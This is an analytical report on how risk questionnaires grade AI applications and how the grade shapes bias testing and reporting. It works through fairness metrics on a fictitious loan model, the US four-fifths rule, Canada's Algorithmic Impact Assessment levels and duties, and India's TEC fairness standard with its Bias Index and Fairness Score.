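# Grading the risk of AI applications by questionnaire, and what the grade does to bias testing and reporting

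## From questionnaire to risk grade, bias test and report

Governments and companies cannot check every artificial intelligence (AI) application with the same care, so many first sort applications by risk. They often use a risk questionnaire, a fixed set of questions whose answers produce a grade such as low, medium or high. The grade should then determine how thoroughly the application is tested for bias, meaning differences in outcomes or errors between groups of people. The results go into a standard report, which has the same contents and layout for every system, so that auditors and regulators can check one system and compare it with others.

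Such questionnaires developed from earlier impact assessments. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies study the effects of major projects before approving them, and agencies began writing a short assessment first to decide whether a project needed the full study. Privacy impact assessments applied the same practice to databases of personal information, and the European Union's data protection law now requires a version of them for high-risk processing. AI questionnaires, including the one behind Canada's impact levels (Level I to Level IV), also use a brief review of every system to decide which ones justify the expense of a detailed review.

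The arrangement works only if the grade measures risk and different grades lead to different testing and reporting, and using a questionnaire does not guarantee either condition.

### A loan model goes through the chain

In this fictitious example, a bank wants a model to approve or refuse personal loans. A project manager answers ten questions about it, such as whether the model refuses people without a human looking at the case, whether a refusal affects someone's housing or livelihood, and whether the training data come from years when the bank treated some groups worse. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points. The bank counts a total of 0 to 6 as low risk, 7 to 12 as medium and 13 to 20 as high. The loan model scores 13, so the bank grades it as high risk.

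Under the bank's rule, an outside tester checks high-risk applications against four fairness metrics, looks at combinations of groups such as older women, and repeats the test every six months. The bank's own staff test medium-risk applications once, before launch, using one metric. Whoever runs the test fills in a report with fixed headings for the model's purpose, the questionnaire answers and grade, the groups and metrics, and the results. A regulator can use the report to recompute the grade from the answers and check whether the testing matched it.

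Now the project manager reconsiders one answer. A loan officer does glance at refusals, so the score for human review drops from 2 points to 0, which lowers the total to 11 and the grade to medium. The model hasn't changed, but the bias test no longer includes the outside tester, three of the metrics or the repeat visits. The lower grade may be right if the loan officer really catches bad refusals, but the manager may also have changed the answer to meet a launch date.

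The process can also fail after grading. A bank may grade its applications faithfully but then run the same bias test on all of them, so the grade appears on the front page of the report but has little other effect.

### What a grade can measure

The bank's ten questions mix three quantities: how much harm a wrong decision does (severity), how likely the system is to be biased (likelihood), and how well the organisation controls the risk (control). Grading schemes differ in which of these they use. A 2002 US law on federal information security, which Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* offers as a model for AI rules, uses only severity, because it has agencies categorise their systems by how much harm would result if someone compromised them.

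*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes software of the same name for carrying out India's fairness standard. Users rate seven domains, from the training data to human oversight, on a five-point scale of risk. The scale mixes criteria about how the system behaves with criteria about how the organisation behaves. The highest level is for models that are easy to manipulate and whose error rates differ significantly, while the next level down is for cases where basic assessment protocols exist and oversight is partly in place. None of the five descriptions mentions how much a wrong decision would hurt anyone.

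Mixing the quantities causes at least two problems. One is that very different applications can get the same grade. If the loan model scores 5 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 1 for weakness of control, and a careless start-up's song recommender scores 1, 3 and 5, both average 3. Yet the loan model needs a thorough test because people may lose a home over its errors, while the start-up mostly needs basic procedures.

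The other is that the process is circular. The grade is supposed to determine how thorough the bias test will be, but a bank can know that its model's error rates differ between groups only after it has run one. Giving credit for good controls has a similar flaw. Testing is the main way to find out whether controls work, yet an organisation that lists impressive safeguards can get a lighter test of them. It seems safer to let severity set the depth of testing, use likelihood to choose which groups and data to examine, and give credit for controls only after a test shows that they work.

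### The fairness metrics, with numbers

Even if the bank's model never receives an applicant's sex or race, it can disadvantage one group through a rule that looks neutral, which UK law treats as indirect discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, distinguishes this from direct discrimination, where someone treats similar people differently because of a protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex, race, caste or age for which people should not be treated unfairly). It also notes that no single definition of fairness is generally accepted. Bias testers therefore use several metrics, and most of the common ones can be calculated from a table like this, in which 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan.

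| | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Approved | 60 | 45 | |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.45 | Statistical parity difference: −0.15; impact ratio: 0.75 |
| Would repay | 60 | 50 | |
| Approved among those who would repay | 54 | 40 | |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | Equal opportunity difference: −0.10 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 | |
| Approved among those who would default | 6 | 5 | |
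| False positive rate | 0.15 | 0.10 | False positive gap: −0.05 |
| Mean of the two gaps | | | Average odds difference: −0.075 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. Subtracting A's rate from B's gives the statistical parity difference, with an ideal value of 0. Dividing B's rate by A's gives the impact ratio, also called disparate impact, with an ideal value of 1. Neither measure accounts for who deserved a loan. The equal opportunity difference does, because it compares approval rates only among people who would repay, which are nine in ten for group A and eight in ten for group B. The false positive gap compares approval rates among people who would default, and the average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps. That mean can mislead because gaps of −0.10 and +0.10 would cancel to 0, even though the model would reject more of the good borrowers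 and approve more of the bad ones in group B than in group A.

These metrics conflict whenever the groups differ in how many members would repay. A flawless model would approve 60 people in group A and 50 in group B, for an equal opportunity difference of 0 and a statistical parity difference of −0.10. Suppose the bank insists on parity instead and approves 15 more people in group B than the original model did. Only 10 of the applicants it had refused there would repay, so at least 5 of the new loans go to people who will default. The parity gap closes, but if all 10 are approved, the equal opportunity difference goes from −0.10 to +0.10, which puts good borrowers in group A at a disadvantage. By another metric, predictive parity, the original model was already close to fair, since 90% of approved applicants in group A and 89% in group B would repay. Brookings cites a 2017 result by the statistician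 Alexandra Chouldechova that three such criteria cannot all hold at once. The exceptions are equal repayment rates or perfect prediction. Somebody therefore has to choose a metric, and a report that doesn't explain the choice leaves out the most contestable step.

The bank would also struggle to fill in the lower half of the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) lists the need for a large set of labelled historical data as the drawback of equal opportunity, and a lender has such data only for past customers.

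The same metric name can also refer to different calculations. Agarwal and colleagues compute statistical parity and disparate impact from the labels in the training data, whereas Prakash and colleagues compute them from the model's predictions. If the bank's training data have the same make-up as the table, the impact ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, for the data and 0.75 for the model. Prakash and colleagues also divide the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, which turns 0.75 into 1.33. The same disparity is then 0.33 from the ideal of 1 instead of 0.25, which changes any combined score that uses these distances. The differences and ratios below put the disadvantaged group first, as in the table.

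### The four-fifths rule

An impact ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold in US guidelines on hiring tests, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued in 1978. The guidelines, as reproduced in EEOC (2024), generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and a rate above four-fifths as no such evidence. EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three groups' impact ratios are 85%, 80% and 75%, so only the American Indian figure is evidence of adverse impact.

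Only employers whose selection process had an adverse impact had to validate it, typically by showing that a test predicts performance on the job or reflects what the job involves. The four-fifths rule resembled a risk grade in that a quick calculation decided who had to do the costly study, and it created a similar temptation. Validation was complex and expensive, as Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, so employers had strong reasons to stay within the rule's threshold.

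A system can easily cross the 0.80 line without becoming fairer. The loan bank could raise its ratio from 0.75 to 0.80 by approving any three more people in group B, creditworthy or not. It could also refuse four more people in group A, which would help nobody but raise the ratio to 45/56, just over 0.80.

Under the 1978 text itself, smaller gaps can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. Raghavan and Kim show why the numbers matter with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. At the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the finding and make men the disadvantaged group. (Even the larger firm's gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level on a chi-squared test, because chance alone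 would produce a gap at least as big about 10% of the time.) American courts have mostly preferred significance tests, and Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio under four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

The rule concerns hiring and similar employment decisions and covers race, sex and ethnic group. The agencies called it a "rule of thumb". Developers who use 0.8 as a pass mark for loans or medical software leave out the rule's exceptions and the follow-up study.

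Its official standing is now also in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's rules are unconstitutional to the extent that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of an employer's likely intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published agenda, summarised by National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. None of this abolishes employers' liability for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act or state law, as HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026)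 points out.

### Six elements of depth

If a grade is to change the testing, it has to change something specific. Depth of testing has six elements:

- Groups and combinations of groups. The EEOC told employers in 1979 that they need not compare subgroups such as Black women, because a procedure fair to each race and each sex was unlikely to harm one. Unlikely is not impossible. Take four sets of 50 applicants, and let a model approve 35 men and 20 women in group A, and 20 men and 35 women in group B. Both groups, and both sexes, have a selection rate of 55%. Women in group A still get loans at little more than half the rate of the men in their group.
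- Metrics. A test of selection rates alone would miss the good borrowers whom the loan model refuses.
- Strictness of limits. Each metric needs a tolerance band, the range around perfect equality that counts as acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues consider fixed limits impractical and want them to depend on context, which gives a risk grade an obvious job to do.
- Amount of data. The firm with ten applicants of each sex cannot learn much from any metric.
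- Independence of the tester. The developer can run the test (self-assessment), or a party with no stake in the system can (independent audit). Prakash and colleagues designed their software for both.
- Repetition. A model that goes on learning from new users can drift away from the results of its first test, and for that reason Brookings calls for repeated audits.

A scheme makes little use of the grade if a high grade tightens only one of these six. Data and limits in particular depend on each other, because a narrow tolerance band is of little use when the sample is so small that chance alone would push a fair model outside it.

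### Kinds of evidence

Whether risk grades work can be assessed with several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Laws and standards show what a grade obliges an organisation to do, but not whether organisations do it. Measurement theory can be used to show, without field data, that a score cannot mean what its users take it to mean. In dataset experiments, researchers train models with a known bias and check whether the metrics detect it, which tests the bias test but not the questionnaire. Studies of people filling in questionnaires can show whether two assessors give the same application the same grade. Public registers and published audits record what organisations have disclosed about systems in use, and gaps in these records are also informative. The most direct evidence would come from a study in which researchers graded a large set of applications, tested them all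 to the same depth, and then checked whether the high-risk ones had done more harm.

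## Canada's scored questionnaire and what its impact levels require

Canada's federal government has set out in writing every step from the questions to the duties that follow from the grade. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples of these decisions, including whether someone qualifies for a benefit, may enter Canada or gets a job in the public service. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire.

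Before launching such a system, a department must fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire and publish the result. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and Appendix C of the Directive lists what the department must do at each level.

### How the points add up

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (page dated May 28, 2026) describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to control the risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a separate score of at most 77.

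| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups the programme serves, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it uses protected attributes | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision, such as health, immigration or policing | 1 | 8 |
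| Impact | How serious, lasting and reversible the effects are | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and what they said | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking measures | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

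The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and 76% to 100% is Level IV (very high). The page gives no rounding rule for scores that fall between these bands, such as 128 points, which is 75.7%.

The score reflects severity, likelihood and control. Questions about how long a decision's effects last measure severity, and questions about whether the training data contain biases concern the likelihood of unfair treatment. Control has its own score but also appears in the data area, where a department reports whether it takes steps to keep personal information accurate. Some points, such as those for the security classification of the data, have little to do with fairness.

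### The 15% discount

The tool reduces the raw impact score by 15% if the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, and otherwise leaves the raw score unchanged.

Suppose a department builds a model to sort claims for a disability benefit, and the department's answers score 130 of the 169 risk points, which is 77%, or Level IV. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the risk score falls 15%, from 130 to 110.5. That is 65% of the maximum, which puts the model at Level III. The minimum number of expert reviewers then falls from two to one, and the department's most senior official can approve the launch instead of the Treasury Board.

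With 61 mitigation points the department would have received no discount, so in this case the last point of mitigation cancels 19.5 points of risk. Riskier projects also gain more, since the discount is a percentage of the risk score. A project with 44 risk points would save only 6.6. The discount can lower the level by one step at most, and only for scores near the bottom of a band or, at Level IV, in roughly its lower half:

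| Raw score | Level without the discount | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 26% to about 29% | II | I |
| 51% to about 59% | III | II |
| 76% to about 88% | IV | III |

De-risking measures alone are worth up to 67 points, so a department can earn the discount with a zero for consultations. Some of the questions also give credit for testing, monitoring and recourse, which the Directive already requires of every department. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Modification du texte de l'outil d'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique* (2025), the French text of the updated questionnaire, has departments report under mitigation whether they have a documented process for testing their data for bias, a way to monitor the system's performance over time and a process for people to contest a decision.

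The question about bias testing is whether a process exists, so a department can truthfully answer yes even if its tests have found a large gap between groups. Departments fill in the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. In the first round, most mitigation questions are about what the department will do, so it earns the credit by promising to do it. The second round produces the published level and is mostly about what the department has done. Even then, the department can answer yes to the questions about consulting other organisations if it only intends to consult them.

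### Severe harm and a moderate grade

Impact and decision are the two areas most closely related to severity, and together they are worth 60 points. A system could score all 60 by making irreversible decisions with very high impacts on people's rights, health and income. If it scored zero everywhere else, its total would be 36%, which is Level II.

Any real system would score some points in the other four areas, and one that makes such decisions would probably use personal information, which the data area covers. But it would still need about 26 of the 109 points available in those areas to reach Level III, and about 68 to reach Level IV. A system with all 109 of those points and none for impact or decision would score 64%, or Level III. Because the points are added together, sensitive data and a complicated design can count for more than the harm that a wrong decision does.

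The April 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defined the levels by severity alone. Level IV was for decisions with very high impacts that are often irreversible and perpetual, which describes the imaginary system exactly. But the questionnaire of the time, according to an earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, gave impact and decision only 49 of 126 points. Full marks in both came to 39%, which was also Level II, and the score determines the duties, rather than the definition.

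The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed widening the definitions of the impact levels to include the system's context and the sensitivity of its data. The 2026 page also describes the levels in these broader terms. This brings the definitions closer to the scoring but makes the level a weaker guide to how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

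### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate a project's risk when the unknown answer is to a risk question.

Suppose that accurate answers would give the benefits model 90 points, or 53%, which is Level III. The department does not know how long a wrongful refusal would affect a claimant or how much it would harm the claimant's health, so it picks the lowest option for both. If this lowers the score by six points, to 84, or just under 50%, the model falls to Level II. At that level, the 2023 rules do not require a human to make the final decision.

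The instruction also weakens the incentive to investigate. A department that looks into the health effects and finds them serious gets a higher score, while one that never looked can choose "little to no impact" and still follow the instructions correctly. The 2025 text does offer an "undetermined" option for two questions that matter for bias: whether the data match the people the system serves, and whether the training data contain biases that could increase discrimination. A department that chooses this option must explain why it cannot tell, which is better than guessing because readers can see what is unknown. But the text gives no point values, so it is unclear from the text whether answering "undetermined" raises the score more than answering that there is no bias.

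Unknown answers should be most common at the start of the design phase, when the department may not have chosen its data yet. The second assessment limits the damage if the department has found the missing answers by then. The instruction is the same in both assessments and was already in the earlier version of the tool.

### What rises with the level

The table lists the duties in the April 2023 text of the Directive, with the two basic duties on testing and monitoring in the last rows.

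| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human must decide | Human must decide |
| Explanation | General explanation on a website | Also an individual explanation to anyone refused | As Level II | As Level II |
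| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Backup plans | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for bias before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
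| Monitoring of outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A deputy head is the most senior official in a department. In the 2023 text, a department could also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A department must give individual explanations when it refuses a benefit or service or takes a regulatory action.

For someone whose claim goes through the benefits model, the boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because a human must make the final decision at Level III and above. Moving from Level III to Level IV adds a second reviewer, higher-level approval and stricter training, but doesn't change the explanation the person receives. The discount therefore matters more to a department with a score of 55% than to one with 77%, because at 55% it removes the requirement that a human make the final decision.

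The Secretariat has since amended the Directive. Its November 2024 proposal kept the numbers of reviewers and the rule on final decisions but required more at Level I, where departments would have to give notice, train staff and get approval for the system from an assistant deputy minister (the rank below deputy head). At every level, humans would have to be able to override the system. The proposal dropped the journal option and the row on backup plans, and it made staff training the same at Levels III and IV, leaving peer review and approval as the only differences between those levels. The final text evidently differs from the proposal in places, since the May 2026 page cites different subsection numbers, but that page confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still rise with the level.

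### Bias testing has the same wording at every level

The Directive's clauses on peer review, training, human intervention and approval refer departments to Appendix C for details, but the clause on bias testing does not. Departments must develop processes before launch to test the data and the underlying model for unintended biases and other factors that may unfairly affect outcomes. This requirement is the same for a tool that routes routine permit renewals as for a model that refuses disability benefits.

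The 2024 proposal would expand the duty to cover accuracy and possible human rights infringements, and would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system. These additions would also apply at every impact level. In 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed testing and monitoring outcomes among the "baseline requirements" that do not vary with the level.

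A uniform duty could still be a demanding one if it set a high standard for everybody. This one leaves nearly all the elements of depth to the department:

| Element of depth | Does the level change it? |
|---|---|
| Groups and combinations | Partly: Gender-based Analysis Plus applies from Level II |
| Metrics | No |
| Strictness of limits | No |
| Amount of data | No |
| Independence of the tester | No, but experts review the department's evidence from Level II |
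| Repetition | Only as a suggestion to review the assessment more often at Levels III and IV |

The suggestion about repetition comes from the 2026 page, which says departments can align these reviews with their monitoring of outcomes. A department at Level IV might therefore monitor more often than one at Level I, but it has no fixed interval to meet. Neither department has to calculate an impact ratio, choose a tolerance band or collect a minimum number of cases.

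The grade therefore affects how much outside scrutiny a system gets far more than how deeply it is tested for bias. One argument for this design is that departments run very different programmes. A metric that suits benefit claims may make no sense for food inspections, so an expert who knows the system might choose a better metric than one set for all departments. But this depends on the expert seeing the test in time and having enough influence to get it changed.

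### Where Gender-based Analysis Plus fits

Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy or programme affects people according to gender and other characteristics, such as age, race and disability. Of the duties that depend on a system's impact level, it comes closest to determining which groups a department examines. Level I systems are exempt, and the duty is the same at Levels II, III and IV.

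Under the November 2024 proposal, a department's analysis should assess how the system, its data and the final decision might affect different groups, citing data where possible. The proposal recommends breaking the data down by gender and including intersecting factors. If a department has no such data, it should identify the gaps. The analysis should also describe the department's measures for dealing with the risks it finds.

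A department could do all this without ever running the model. It might observe that older women apply for the benefit more often than other groups and have work histories that are harder to document, then promise to train its claims officers. This would help prepare a bias test by identifying a combination of groups worth testing, but it would not show whether the model rejects valid claims from older women more often than those from other people.

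The questionnaire itself comes closer to a real test. In the 2025 text, departments report whether they have assessed how well the system performs for people with several identity factors, and whether they have tested it with people who have various disabilities. If they found gaps between groups, they report whether these are justified and what they did about them. They also report whether any variable could be a proxy for a protected attribute, as a postal code can be for race.

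A department can answer no to these questions as long as it explains why. The question about identity factors is also part of the impact area, on the risk side of the score, so the result of a bias test can affect the grade. If a gap between groups adds risk points, a department that tests thoroughly may receive a higher impact level than one that tests superficially and finds nothing.

### What the peer reviewer checks

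From Level II upward, the department has to hire or recruit expert reviewers before launch. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should have both technical and ethical expertise, and normally at least five years of relevant experience. The guide recommends choosing them from outside the department and allowing, for example, one to three months for the review. At Levels II and III, the reviewers produce a single report, even if several people contribute. Level IV requires at least two independent reports.

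The reviewer first compares the department's questionnaire answers with the other documents to confirm the impact level. If an answer is wrong and the assessment needs updating, the reviewer should stop until the department has discussed and addressed the discrepancy. The final report includes a statement that validates the level. In the loan example, a reviewer could have asked the project manager for evidence that the loan officer catches bad refusals.

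Peer review can catch a Level IV system that a department has graded as Level II, but it misses a Level II system graded as Level I, because Level I systems get no peer review. If wrong or unknown answers put a system at Level I, no reviewer will see them. Under the 2024 proposal, an assistant deputy minister would approve every assessment, and the department would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair before launch. That would give Level I systems some scrutiny, though the approving official is also responsible for the programme.

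The guide suggests that the department give the reviewer evidence that it has tested both the data and the model for bias, along with its mitigation measures and the completed Gender-based Analysis Plus. The reviewer should also receive the model's performance results and metrics and, where possible, access to the model. An expert with these documents could notice that a department had compared men with women but never looked at older women, or had measured selection rates but not errors.

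The guide lets expert reviewers assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they do not have to repeat the bias test. Two reviewers at Level IV may both rely on the department's calculations. The reviewers are independent of each other, and ideally of the department, but the bias test can still be a self-assessment.

The review also has limited influence. The guide separates major issues, which often call for substantial changes before launch, from minor ones, and it gives the use of different metrics or testing as an example of a minor issue. Yet the choice of metric can determine whether a model looks fair. The loan model was close to equal on predictive parity but had an impact ratio of 0.75. A reviewer can call a badly chosen metric a major issue, but the department may reject the recommendation if it gives its reasons. The assistant deputy minister considers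 the report and the response before launch. The department also publishes the review or a plain-language summary before launch, but publishing its own response is optional.

### From 48 risk questions to 65

The questionnaire has grown with nearly every review of the Directive. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* has an early version with around 57 questions in total. The ADR Association's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* reproduces a later version with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation.

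The next increase in questions came from the Directive's third review. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the rules did not properly address whether a department had good reasons to automate a decision. Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) announced new questions about those reasons and about effects on people with disabilities, and the question counts rose to 51 and 34. In the same review, the Secretariat recommended two changes outside the questionnaire: extending bias testing from data to models and making Gender-based Analysis Plus mandatory. The 2023 text includes both duties, but only Gender-based Analysis Plus depends on the impact level.

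The fourth review, which began in the summer of 2024, led to the present 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said the review aimed to strengthen the assessment of human rights and of effects on people with disabilities, fill gaps and clarify unclear questions. The review proposed asking, among other things, whether variables could be proxies for protected characteristics, how seriously the system would affect people it wrongly included or overlooked, and whether the department had tried to reduce bias while developing and testing the model.

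| Area | Points with 51 risk questions | Points with 65 risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 (21%) | 22 (13%) |
| System | 0 | 17 (10%) |
| Algorithm | 6 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| Decision | 7 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Impact | 42 (33%) | 52 (31%) |
| Data | 44 (35%) | 55 (33%) |
| **Raw impact score** | **126** | **169** |
| **Mitigation score** | **46** | **77** |

The system and algorithm areas grew most, from 6 points to 32, or from 5% of the raw score to 19%, so whether staff can explain a model and whether it uses protected attributes can now noticeably affect the impact level. The impact and decision areas gained 11 points, but their share fell from 39% to 36%. Mitigation points for consultations rose from 2 to 10, although a department can still get the discount without consultations.

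The maximum score grew but the percentage bands stayed the same, so levels from different years are hard to compare. A total of 65 points was 52% of the maximum under the earlier version (Level III) and is now 38% (Level II). A system that kept those 65 points would need about 21 more from the new or rewritten questions to stay at Level III. World Privacy Forum (2024) had already noted that the designers kept revising the criteria, the requirements and the scoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also produced guidance on filling in the questionnaire, which its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes as a way to make the answers better and more consistent.

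## India's fairness standard, from risk questionnaire to certificate

Under India's fairness standard, TEC 57050:2023, the risk grade helps set the data and limits for the bias test, whereas in Canada a higher impact level mostly brings more reviewers and more senior approval. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, published the standard on July 7, 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. It is voluntary, and organisations can also use it for systems outside telecoms.

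TEC opened a public consultation on February 22, 2022 and closed it two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. NASSCOM (2022), India's software industry association, reports that TEC asked, among other things, how to classify AI systems for a fairness assessment. TEC issued a draft that December.

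Avinash Agarwal, a TEC official, took part in nearly every stage of the work on the standard. He led the 2022 paper that introduced its two combined scores, the Bias Index and the Fairness Score. Industry groups sent him their comments on the draft, and he co-wrote later papers that explain the standard and describe software for it. These papers are well informed, but an outside evaluation would carry more weight.

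### Three steps

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe the assessment as three steps:

1. The assessor fills in a questionnaire about possible sources of bias in the training data, the model's design and the conditions of use. The answers make the risk of bias high, medium or low.
2. The assessor chooses fairness metrics that suit the use, such as the statistical parity difference or the equal opportunity difference, and sets a limit for each.
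3. The assessor tests the system in several scenarios and compares outcomes by race, gender, age and other protected attributes, both before and after launch.

The standard concentrates on data in tables and on supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes. The bank's loan model fits both, since each row of its data records whether a past borrower repaid.

### What makes a system high risk

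*The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), a consultation response from the software trade association BSA, quotes part of the draft's description of high risk. A system could be high risk if it might have a "substantially negative impact on the safety and security of individuals", if it might significantly affect someone's eligibility for certain benefits, or if it aims to correct existing biases in society.

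The first two criteria concern severity. A model that sorts disability claims would clearly meet the second, while the loan model would meet it only if the assessor counted a loan as a benefit. The criterion about correcting biases concerns the system's purpose. It would cover, for example, a recruitment tool built to hire more people from disadvantaged castes. This makes some sense, because a failure would hurt the people the tool was supposed to help.

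In their 2025 account of the final standard, Agarwal and colleagues describe a questionnaire about where bias might come from, which concerns likelihood. The standard therefore seems to mix severity and likelihood, as Canada's questionnaire does. Neither BSA nor the 2025 account gives points or cut-offs, so it is unclear from them how an assessor should grade a benefits system with excellent data or a song recommender with terrible data.

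### What the grade changes

The grade helps determine which data are used for testing, how much variation those data need, and which limits are acceptable. For the loan model, more variation could mean adding applicants from rural areas or enough older women to measure their approval rate separately. A stricter limit could mean allowing a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

It makes sense for one grade to govern both the test data and the tolerance limits, because a tester who halves a tolerance band needs roughly four times as many cases to avoid wrongly flagging more fair models.

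But the 2025 account gives no quantities, so two assessors who agree that the loan model is high risk could still test it on very different samples, one on 500 applicants and the other on 50,000. The metrics depend on the system's use, and the organisation or its regulator decides whether an outsider runs the test. The link between grade and test is therefore clear in principle, but its strength depends on the numbers assessors choose.

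### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

Five metrics for each of several protected attributes make a long list, and the standard's combined scores shorten it. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it in their 2022 paper from the distance between each metric and its ideal value:

Bias Index = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the distances for the n metrics. The formula gives their root mean square, which is the square root of the mean of their squares. Squaring stops positive and negative distances from cancelling and gives larger distances more weight.

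The Fairness Score combines the Bias Indexes, B₁ to Bₘ, of all m protected attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

Fairness Score = 1 − √((B₁² + B₂² + … + Bₘ²) / m)

A perfectly fair system has Bias Indexes of 0 and a Fairness Score of 1. Suppose again that the loan model's training data have the same make-up as in the earlier table. The first two metrics come from those data and the other three from the model's decisions.

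| Metric | Value | Ideal | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (data) | −0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Impact ratio (data) | 0.83 | 1 | 0.0278 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| False positive gap | −0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Average odds difference | −0.075 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| **Mean of the squares** | | | **0.0112** |
| **Bias Index (square root)** | | | **0.106** |

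If this is the only protected attribute, the Fairness Score is 1 − 0.106, or 0.894. If the bank also tests for age and finds almost no bias, with a Bias Index of 0.02, the Fairness Score rises to 0.924, although group B's applicants are no better off. The Bias Index for their attribute is still 0.106, so a report needs to give the separate indexes alongside the overall score.

### The 10% band and the 0.9 mark

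Agarwal and colleagues used a tolerance band of ±10%, which allows a difference between −0.10 and 0.10 and a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. They therefore treated an attribute as unbiased if its Bias Index was at most 0.1, and a system as fair if its Fairness Score was at least 0.9. Their band is narrower than the American four-fifths rule, which they interpreted as a tolerance of 20%. The impact ratio of 0.83 in the bank's data would pass the four-fifths rule but falls outside their band.

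If every metric is inside the band, the Fairness Score is at least 0.9, but a model can also reach 0.9 with a metric outside the band. For example, a model trained on perfectly balanced data might approve 90% of good borrowers in group A but only 70% in group B, while approving bad borrowers at the same rate in both groups. The equal opportunity difference is then −0.20, twice the limit. The average odds difference is −0.10 and the other three metrics are ideal, so the Bias Index is exactly 0.10 and the model passes as unbiased.

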